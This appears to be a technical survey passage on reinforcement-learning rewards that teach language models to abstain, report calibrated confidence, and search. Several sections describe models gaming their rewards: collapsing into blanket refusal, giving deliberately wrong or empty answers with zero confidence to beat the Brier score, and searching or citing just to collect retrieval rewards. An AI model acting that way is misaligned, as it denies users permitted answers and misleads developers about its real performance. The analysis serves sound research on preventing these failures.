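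Averaging the advantages over all possible groups gives the threshold this reward creates. For a model that almost always answers, the threshold is about 33% with groups of four, 22% with groups of eight and 14% with groups of sixteen. As answers become rare, it rises to 50% for every group size, because most groups that affect training then contain one answer and the rest abstentions. The threshold therefore depends on the group size and on how often the model currently answers, neither of which is related to how harmful an error is.

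Experiments with different group sizes partly support this calculation. With groups of four, *KARL*'s Llama model got 32.2% of Natural Questions right and declined 56.8%, compared with 42.7% and 40.6% with groups of eight. The researchers attribute the difference to questions being wrongly marked as unknown when groups are small. But groups of sixteen gave almost the same results as groups of eight, although the lower threshold should have led to more answers. Group size may matter less once groups are large enough to reliably include at least one right response to most questions the model can answer.

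*KARL*'s reward has no parameter like λ that a developer can set to match the harm errors do. A developer could require more than one correct response before treating a question as known, but eight samples are too few to set a high threshold precisely. Even if all eight had to be correct, a question with a 90% success rate would count as known only 43% of the time, and one with an 80% success rate would still count as known 17% of the time.

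TIAR's derivation is easier to adapt. For any error penalty λ, the loss avoided by abstaining minus the gain given up is λ(1−p) − p. Using this difference as the abstention reward would keep the usual threshold of λ/(1+λ), as long as GRPO's normalization did not distort it. Pan and colleagues tested only λ = 1.

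## Scoring a stated confidence instead of an abstention

An and Xu's method lets a model mark its answers only as "sure" or "unsure". If the model gave a number instead, a developer could choose after training how confident it must be for its answer to be shown. During training, the model would answer every question and state its confidence c, such as 0.6. In use, a separate rule would replace the answer with "I don't know" if c is below the developer's threshold. A clinic could set the threshold at 0.9 and a quiz app could set it at 0, using the same model.

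Training this way removes the option of refusing everything, but the reward must still give the model a reason to report its confidence accurately.

### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that also works for confidence reports. It is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model that answers "Wout Weghorst" has a 60% chance of being right:

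| Reported confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If p is the probability of being right, the average loss is

$$p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. This makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule.

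Some plausible penalties lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between report and outcome, the same model would lose 0.48 on average by reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 by claiming certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two other rewards from 2026 are not proper. Ma and colleagues' reward uses the absolute difference between the report and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Luo and colleagues' rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that separates them well can decide when to abstain if the developer adjusts the threshold afterwards, but a user could not take its "90%" literally.

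### From error penalties to the Brier score

The Brier score is closely related to the ternary reward. Take the version of the ternary reward that gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, so that the threshold is t. Suppose the model answers when c is above t and abstains otherwise, and average its score over thresholds drawn evenly from 0 to 1. If its answer is right, the average is

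$$\int_0^c 1\,dt+\int_c^1 t\,dt = c+\frac{1-c^2}{2}=\frac{2-(1-c)^2}{2}$$

If its answer is wrong, it earns credit only at the thresholds where it abstains:

$$\int_c^1 t\,dt=\frac{1-c^2}{2}$$

One formula covers both cases:

$$\text{average score}=\frac{1}{2}\left[1+Y-(Y-c)^2\right]$$

Maximizing correctness minus the Brier loss is therefore the same as maximizing the average ternary score over all thresholds. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues succeeded when they averaged the reward over thresholds, after failing when they drew thresholds at random. The averaged reward scores each response at every threshold instead of a single random one.

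### Training with correctness minus the Brier loss

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call training with this reward RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". Their model reasons about the question, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty and does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

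The training set contained 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. Answering requires information from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

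In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence, and an AUROC of 0.5 is chance:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
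| Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, training with RLCR gave nearly the same accuracy as training with the binary reward, and much lower calibration error. It also did better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, especially on the other datasets.

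Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy on mathematics with a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the binary reward. Here the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also maintained accuracy on HotpotQA when the researchers trained OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

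Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written discussion of uncertainty. Adding that discussion to the model trained with a binary reward reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the discussion and 0.03 with it. The discussion also lengthened its responses from 113 tokens to 249.

#### Good calibration with limited knowledge of errors

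RLCR was much less successful at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier loss on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the loss of about 0.24 it would have had if the model had reported 62% confidence in every answer. The model's AUROC of 0.69 is close to that of the model Yona and colleagues simulated, which had to give up about half of its right answers to make errors rare.

The results on individual datasets also varied more than the averages suggest. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model got 12% of questions right and had a calibration error of 0.34, so it must have been mostly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right with a calibration error of 0.30, so it must have been mostly underconfident. The model's confidence seems not to have differed enough between very hard and very easy datasets.

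One SimpleQA question asks who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek", noted that this person was not well known in the field, and reported 0.25 confidence. The model trained with a binary reward gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. Withholding answers with confidence below 0.5 would have blocked the first answer but not the second.

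Newer methods build on RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states about its reasoning process. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) starts from the same reward but trains models to reason about a distribution of answers. This could address a weakness that Damani and colleagues found when they sampled several answers to each question. Outside HotpotQA, the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

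### Why correctness needs its own reward

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, its average Brier loss is p(1−p), which is largest at p = 0.5. On hard questions, where p is below 0.5, the model can therefore reduce its loss by choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct.

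Adding a reward for correctness can reverse this incentive. The table gives the average reward for a model that reports its true chance of being right, where the weight is the number of points it earns for a right answer before subtracting the Brier loss:

| Chance of being right | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
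| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

Damani and colleagues saw this failure when they took a model already trained to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and continued training it with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which amounts to blanket refusal. Applying the Brier reward only to the discussion and confidence, and not to the answer, kept accuracy at 62.0%, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

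The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If a model also gets one point for a correct answer, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores higher on average than an honest answer that has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

In a test of predicting a random draw from five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time, while one trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. Training with the logarithmic score did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, so a model does not always fail when it has an incentive to.

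#### A weight above 1

RLCR gives correctness a weight of 1, which is just enough to stop deliberate errors from earning more than honest attempts. Che and colleagues argue for a higher weight because, with a weight of 1, the average reward is p², where p is the chance of being right, and this is almost flat near zero. Improving from a 5% to a 6% chance of being right adds only 0.0011 to the reward with a weight of 1, but 0.0111 with a weight of 2. Any weight above 1 keeps the slope above zero even on questions the model always gets wrong. The extra weight does not change which confidence report scores best, since the reward for correctness does not depend on the report.

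The extra reward gives more weight to the score at a threshold of zero, where the model should always answer, than to the scores at other thresholds. RLCR did not collapse with a weight of 1, so the higher weight may matter mainly when a training set has many questions the model almost never gets right.

### Results on the mixture that caused refusal

Che and colleagues tested a weight of 2 on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made their models refuse everything at λ = 4.5. After training, they withheld any answer with a stated confidence below 82%, the threshold that corresponds to λ = 4.5.

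Neither the 1.5-billion-parameter model nor the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed into refusal. In three runs with the smaller model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the larger model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier loss of 0.05.

These results are weaker evidence that the models learned which questions to decline. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, each model would have had almost the same loss, 0.22 and 0.05, by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. Some of the rise in accuracy may also come from the models learning the answers to their training questions, and a model that is right 94% of the time has few questions left to decline.

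The researchers trained a small linear function, called a probe, to calculate the model's confidence from its internal state at the end of the question, instead of having the model state its confidence in words. The probe therefore gave the same confidence whether the model went on to answer "Wout Weghorst" or "Virgil van Dijk". Che and colleagues call the probe the main limit on their smaller model's results, since coverage started at 47% on questions that model got right more than 90% of the time. They did not test whether stated confidence would work as well.

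### Whether stated confidence measures correctness

RLCR uses stated confidence, but Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions what such numbers measure. Kumaran tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Think. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

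The confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale. The probabilities the models gave their answer tokens showed no reliable difference.

This gap could arise even if a model's confidence is a genuine but inaccurate estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low will make choices that its confidence predicts well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each confidence rating that the token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49.

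The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about whether its answer is correct. This is reasonable for those four models but less so for models that reason at length, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's internal state immediately after it answered. The probe predicted the later choice to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Before the model answered, the AUROC for correctness was 0.53. This is a reason to doubt that a probe reading only the question, like the one Che and colleagues used, would work well on questions of less extreme difficulty.

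These findings come from models not trained with RLCR. Kumaran suggests that ordinary training may reward a cautious or confident style without tying it to correctness, which RLCR's reward does. On HotpotQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 after RLCR, compared with 0.50 after training with a binary reward. Nobody has yet repeated the commitment test on a model trained with RLCR.

Token probabilities remain a strong alternative. In the model trained with a binary reward, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. These probabilities were far too high, but a developer could use a separate set of questions to adjust them without changing how they rank the answers. On the other datasets, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60 and RLCR's stated confidence had 0.68, so the stated confidence was more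 useful on unfamiliar questions.

### When to train the model to abstain directly

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. The ternary model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. But the test required the ternary model to answer every question and state its confidence, which its training had never scored. So the comparison doesn't show which model would make better decisions about when to answer at a confidence threshold of 0.5, the only threshold the ternary reward teaches. Damani and colleagues recommend abstention rewards when the main aim is to teach a model to abstain rather than to make it more accurate.

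A direct reward for abstention also focuses on confidence errors that change whether the model answers. Suppose an answer has an 85% chance of being right, but the model reports 95%. This adds only 0.01 to the average Brier loss. But with a threshold of 90% and the matching error penalty of 9, the model answers when it should abstain and loses half a point on average. Confusing 10% with 20% adds the same amount to the Brier loss, even though it would not affect any decision at that threshold.

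Averaging only over high thresholds to solve this problem would create another, because every report below the lowest threshold would earn the same score. In simulations, Che and colleagues made the Brier score constant below a threshold of 0.75. The model's confidence got stuck at 0.7499 in one case and settled above the threshold in others, which led the model to answer questions it should have declined. A developer could give high thresholds more weight, but the lower ones need some weight too.

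A stated confidence prevents errors only if software withholds the doubtful answers or users take the number into account. Someone who reads the raw response about the Jerlov Award still sees an invented winner. A model that abstains directly does not produce the name, and it can stop after a few words instead of writing an answer that software will withhold.

Direct abstention is safest when answering every question would already earn a positive score. Che and colleagues think this may explain why TruthRL avoided collapse. Its error penalty was only 1, and its training data may have kept average accuracy above the threshold for a positive score.

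## Agents that can answer, search or decline

A model that is unsure of an answer can sometimes look it up. TruthRL's models answered better with web pages in the prompt, but they could not choose what to look for. A search agent writes its own queries and decides after each result whether to answer, search again or decline.

### When a search is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has a 0.6 probability of being right if it answers now. A search costs 0.1 points and changes that probability to either 0.95 or 0.3, with equal chance. The agent can still decline after searching, so the expected reward for a search is

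$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;p'-\lambda(1-p'))\bigr]-k$$

where p′ is the probability of being right after the search and k is the search's cost. Declining at once earns zero, so the best choice depends on λ:

| λ | Answer now | Search, then answer or decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.525 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Search |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.30 | Search |
| 20 | −7.40 | −0.10 | Decline |

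With λ = 3, answering at a probability of 0.95 is worth 0.80. A probability of 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.75, so the agent should decline and earn zero. The average of these two outcomes is 0.40, or 0.30 after the 0.10 deduction for searching. If the agent had to answer after searching, the search would be worth −0.60, the same as answering at once, so at this penalty the search helps only by letting the agent learn whether to decline.

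In this example, the agent should answer immediately when λ is below 0.6, search when it is between 0.6 and 15, and decline without searching when it is above 15. The deduction for searching affects whether the agent should search, but not its threshold for answering afterwards, because the deduction applies whether it then answers or declines.

### How accuracy-only training removes declining

Search-R1, a training method from 2025, gives a search agent a binary reward and charges nothing for searches, so declining never pays.

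In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method and tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted from a copy of Wikipedia. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain, but within 100 training steps its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

Every model in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often without the evidence than with it, so the original 47% does not show that the model was good at noticing missing evidence. Training therefore removed a general tendency to decline more than an ability to decline when evidence was missing.

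*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in a small test of 80 questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 18.75% of them, while a version trained with an accuracy reward to search declined 3.65% and was ten points more accurate.

Access to search can reduce abstention even without further training. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

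### EchoSpec's reward for evidence

Yang and colleagues trained their own agent on altered copies of Wikipedia. In some they deleted the passage that supports the answer, and in others they added repeated claims, true or false. The reward depends on whether the agent found the supporting passage:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, passage retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, passage not retrieved | α |
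| Abstention, passage deleted | 1 |
| Abstention, passage available | 0 |
| Wrong answer, or any answer when the passage is missing from the corpus | −λ |

If a question is answerable and the agent has found the passage, answering is the better choice when its chance of being correct is above the usual threshold of λ/(1+λ). If the agent has not found the passage, the threshold rises to λ/(α+λ). The main runs used λ = 0.1 and α = 0.25, which gives thresholds of 9% and 29%.

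The agent also earns up to 0.45 points for retrieving the passage and the articles that lead to it. It keeps this bonus whether it answers or abstains, so the bonus doesn't change either threshold. The bonus makes searching more attractive, as intended.

These thresholds apply only when the question is certain to be answerable. Suppose instead that the agent has not found the passage, and that its best answer would have a 50% chance of being right if the passage exists. Abstaining then has the higher expected score once the chance that the passage is missing exceeds about 6%. Most of the incentive to abstain therefore comes from the full point for abstaining when the passage is missing, not from the small error penalty.

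This reward also teaches the agent to decline when it lacks evidence, even if it knows the answer. The agent loses points for giving a correct answer from memory when the supporting passage is missing, so it is not simply learning to recognize what it doesn't know.

Yang and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When they included it, abstention on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. This fits Che and colleagues' analysis, in which the division raises the threshold for answering from the intended 9% to 50% when a model rarely answers.

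After the full training, the Qwen2.5-7B agent abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was present. That gap is hardly larger than in untrained models. A single run with Llama-3.1-8B did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively.

Results on seven standard question sets give better evidence of selective abstention. EchoSpec's Qwen agent declined about a quarter of the questions. The released Search-R1 agent got 22% of the declined questions right, compared with 44% of the questions that the EchoSpec agent chose to answer.

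### Basing the abstention reward on earlier success

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, make the reward for abstaining depend on how often an agent could already answer each question. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining starts at

$$1-p^{\gamma}$$

where p is the success rate of an agent trained without an incentive to abstain, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" factor γ is between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage answering. If p is 0.3, abstaining earns 0.70 at γ = 1 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2.

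The method then adjusts this reward according to how often the agent abstains. The expected abstention rate is the average of 1 − p^γ across the batch. If the agent abstains more than expected, the reward falls towards −1, and if it abstains less, the reward rises towards 1. For example, if the expected rate is 20% and the actual rate is 60%, a reward of 0.21 falls to −0.39, which is less than the reward for a wrong answer. To keep the reward from jumping between steps, the method smooths the measured rate and changes the reward in increments.

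An answer earns its point with probability p, so before this adjustment, answering is the better choice if p is above 1 − p^γ, assuming the agent's success rate has not changed. The threshold is 50% at γ = 1 and about 25% at γ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues instead compare p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which would wrongly put the threshold at 3% for γ = 0.2.

#### Training and results

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then used GRPO on 5,000 questions from MuSiQue and a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, after removing questions that the agent always or never got right in preliminary attempts. The agent attempted each question 16 times, with up to 20 turns per attempt. A language model judged the answers and rewarded citations that supported every step of the reasoning.

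The table gives average results on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the score per hundred questions at λ = 1 in the last column. Thresholds for AWA-RL leave out the batch adjustment:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 21.5 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 0.60 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 29.7 |
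| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.25 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.4 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 29.9 |

At γ = 0.2, the agent avoided 15.7 errors per hundred questions and lost only 2.3 right answers. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave almost the same hallucination rate but lost another 4.1 right answers. The advantage nearly disappears at more cautious settings, where AWA-RL with γ = 1 and a fixed reward of 0.6 have almost the same score.

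Zhang and colleagues consider γ = 0.2 the best setting because it has the highest RA-F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over answered ones. Replacing an answer with an abstention raises RA-F1 whenever the answer's chance of being right is below half the current RA-F1. The best agent's RA-F1 was 0.585, so abstaining helps when that chance is below about 29%. This is equivalent to an error penalty of about 0.4 when a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. With an error penalty of 1, γ = 1 is better than γ = 0.2.

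The agent's abstention rate did not closely follow question difficulty. At γ = 0.2, the agent declined 34.1% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and got 15.1% wrong. It declined only 13.7% of the questions in MuSiQue, which were harder for it, and got 46.8% wrong.

#### Declining without searching

The difference between fixed and adjusted rewards was much larger when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning on successful searches. A fixed reward of 0.05 then led the agent to decline 99.9% of questions, although the threshold was only 5%. GRPO's normalization may explain this. When every attempted answer is wrong, as is common for an untrained agent, normalization makes a reward of 0.05 as strong as one of 0.8, so the agent can learn to decline before it learns to search.

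AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 avoided this collapse, answering 45.9% of questions correctly, declining 24.6% and getting 29.5% wrong. The batch adjustment probably helped most, since it can make the reward for abstaining negative, reversing the direction of training. But the researchers did not test the adjustment separately from the reward based on earlier success.

They also mixed unanswerable questions into training with a binary reward. When these made up 30% of the questions, the agent trained from scratch declined 52.2% of test questions, while the fine-tuned one declined only 1.8%. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data led to abstention rates of 11% to 13%. Adjusting the share of unanswerable examples was therefore a poor way to control abstention.

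A later test of AWA-RL's released weights was less favourable. Yang and colleagues allowed the agent four searches on one set of questions whose evidence had been deleted. It never explicitly abstained, and in 59.6% of cases it asked for a fifth search. With eight searches allowed, it still abstained less than 1% of the time, so the four-search limit doesn't fully explain the result. However, the agent also received fewer passages per search than in its original tests.

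### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

Liu and colleagues' method, BAPO, uses a rule similar to the one in *KARL*. It gives 0.5 points for "I don't know" only if none of the agent's eight attempts at a question is right. To protect early learning, it withholds this reward until accuracy stops improving, unless abstentions fall below 5%. After that, it still withholds the reward when the eight attempts produce at least four different answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

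Across four question sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with BAPO gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than a version trained for accuracy alone, and only about one fewer right answer. Unlike AWA-RL, it declined more often on MuSiQue (24% of questions) than on easier sets. The accuracy-trained version tried each declined question five times and failed every time on 76.7% of them. This is good evidence that the agent was declining harder questions, though a similarly trained model could answer nearly a quarter of them correctly at least once in five attempts.

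Experiments with a smaller 3-billion-parameter model show what the restrictions contribute:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 38.4% |
| BAPO without either form of withholding | 37.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% |
| Always 0.5 | 30.6% | 53.1% | 16.3% |

Liu and colleagues describe the last version as far too conservative. However, it scores 14.3 points per hundred questions at an error penalty of 1, which corresponds to a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, while BAPO scores 6.4. BAPO scores higher on the researchers' reliability measure, which *KARL* also uses and which can give higher scores to models that guess. The restrictions preserve right answers, but whether they are worth having depends on how harmful an error is.

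### Charging for searches

None of these rewards penalizes searching, so an agent has little reason to stop. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions and its cost kept rising. For most models, the most expensive failures were attempts to answer such questions.

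Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, found that accuracy-only training encourages unnecessary searching. By step 50, their agent searched on nearly every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. When they added a fixed penalty for searching, the agent stopped making searches it needed, and its training collapsed around step 250.

Their method, SAAS, estimates whether each question needs a search by having the current agent attempt it both with and without the search tool:

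- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search incurs a charge.
- If only attempts with search are right, the charge applies only to searches beyond the fewest that any right attempt used.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

SAAS penalizes searches only when the final answer is fully correct, so the penalty only helps the agent choose between ways of reaching the right answer. If all eight attempts at a hard question are completely wrong, they all receive zero reward, however many searches each one used. If each search instead lowered the reward by 0.1 regardless of the answer, the attempt with the fewest searches would receive the highest reward, and training would encourage the agent to guess without searching.

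SAAS also introduces the search penalty only after accuracy stops improving. Across seven question sets, the resulting 3-billion-parameter agent got 45.8% right with an average of 1.13 searches. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy fell to 40.9% with 0.95 searches. When the researchers decided before training which questions needed a search and never updated those decisions, accuracy was 42.8%. An earlier experiment suggests that updating helps because agents need to search for fewer questions as training continues. The share of questions an agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

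The 7-billion-parameter agent got 48.7% right with 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, another method for reducing needless searches, reached 49.8% but averaged 2.19 searches. The SAAS agent still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

SAAS has no reward for declining, and adding one would create a new problem. If the agent were penalized for searches that end in "I don't know", declining immediately would always receive a higher reward than declining after a failed search. Early in training, this could discourage the agent from learning to search. Removing the penalty for those searches would remove that incentive, but the agent could then search endlessly before declining.

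### Paying for useful searches

An agent may also search badly. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined a 3-billion-parameter agent trained only on final answers. In 23.4% of cases, the agent did not search, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. Its searches found the answer in 43% of these cases, compared with 64% of the others.

The training method DeSA first rewards a search agent only for retrieving text that contains the correct answer, and then only for answering correctly. This reduced the share of cases with faulty searches to 7.0% and led to better answers than giving both rewards together.

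Rewards for retrieval can encourage an agent to search just for the reward. In DeSA's first stage, an agent earns the full reward for finding the right page even if it then gives a wrong answer, which is why the second stage matters. EchoSpec rewards each useful article only once, so retrieving it again earns nothing. AWA-RL subtracts points for irrelevant citations, because an agent could otherwise cite every document it had found.

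### Trusting repeated claims

An error penalty cannot help an agent that is confident for a bad reason. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to Wikipedia and left the true evidence in place. Depending on the agent, 58% to 73% of previously correct answers changed to the false one.

One question asked when the employer of the architect William Flannery entered publishing. The employer, William Randolph Hearst, did so in 1887, but the added false pages gave 1890. Search-R1 searched once, found those pages and answered 1890. The EchoSpec agent made two more searches about Hearst and found the correct year.

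Agents followed the eight false copies in 25% to 34% of cases when they had also retrieved the true passage, and in 70% to 85% when they had not. This suggests that the main problem is that agents stop searching too soon. However, when made to search at least three times, Search-R1 still adopted the false answer 55.5% of the time, down from 69.1%.

Training with an error penalty alone did not help either, leaving the rate at 69.4%. Before applying the penalty, EchoSpec trains the agent on examples of searches that continue past the false pages to the original source. To create them, the researchers gave a larger model the titles of the articles it needed, then removed this hint from the examples. The full method reduced the rate to 28.9%.

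### "Not found" and "does not exist"

A failed search does not show that a question has no answer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Wikipedia contains the answer, and each new search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. After three failed searches, there is still a one-in-three chance that Wikipedia contains the answer. Repeating the same query adds almost no information, so the number of searches is a poor measure of how thoroughly an agent has looked.

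In one of AWA-RL's examples, the agent had to find the total length of a city's highways. It correctly identified the city as Nanjing, but the pages it found gave only their density, so it replied that it did not have enough information. This is a case of "not found", since the total length exists.

By contrast, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" has no answer because tigers do not lay eggs. An agent can find evidence for this, but pages rarely state that something is unknown or impossible. Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support one.

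Adding ten artificial documents per question, each about the lack of an answer, raised average abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because searches rarely returned them. Putting examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised average abstention to 63.4%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

AWA-RL, BAPO and EchoSpec each use the same response whether a question has no answer or the agent could not find one. A reward could separate these cases by treating "this question has no answer" as an answer, scoring 1 if right and −λ if wrong, and giving 0 for "I could not find it". As in EchoSpec, the full point could also require the agent to have retrieved supporting evidence. Training would then need questions that really have no answer, because deleting a passage creates only "not found" cases.

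## Testing whether the model learned what it knows

A search agent that replies "I could not find it" may have looked carefully, or it may just decline often. The same doubt applies to every model trained with an error penalty, because errors fall whether the model declines the questions it would get wrong or just declines more questions overall. To tell which happened, a tester has to find out what the model would have answered if it hadn't declined.

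### Two models that decline equally often

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and two models would each get 500 right if they had to answer them all. Both decline 400. The selective model declines questions it would get right only 10% of the time, so it gives up 40 right answers and keeps 460. The other model picks its 400 at random, so it gives up 200 and keeps 300. The table adds two simple policies for comparison:

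| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Forced-answer accuracy on declined questions | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 460 | 140 | 400 | 10% | 320 | 40 |
| Random | 300 | 300 | 400 | 50% | 0 | −600 |
| Answers everything | 500 | 500 | 0 | – | 0 | −1,000 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Both models abstain on 40% of questions, so the abstention rate doesn't show how they choose which ones to decline. At λ = 3, even declining questions at random scores 400 points more than answering all of them. Scoring higher than the untrained model therefore doesn't show that training taught the model anything about its own knowledge.

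Accuracy on answered questions separates the two models, at 77% and 50%, but only because both could answer the same number of questions correctly. Suppose a third model could answer 800 of the questions correctly and declined 400 at random. It would get 480 right and 120 wrong, for an accuracy of 80% and a score of 360 at λ = 1. Both measures would rank it above the selective model, even though it would have scored 600 by answering everything. The penalty score measures how useful a model is at a given penalty for errors, but it combines how many questions the model can answer correctly with how well it selects which ones to decline.

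### A test procedure

1. Ask each question several times with abstention allowed, then again with an instruction to answer. Count any remaining refusals separately. Running the original model on the declined questions as well will show whether training damaged the ability to answer.

2. Compare forced-answer accuracy on the declined questions with the threshold, and with accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. At λ = 3 both models pass the first comparison, because 10% and 50% are both below 75%. The second exposes the random model, whose accuracy is 50% on both sets, while the selective model's is 10% on one and 77% on the other.

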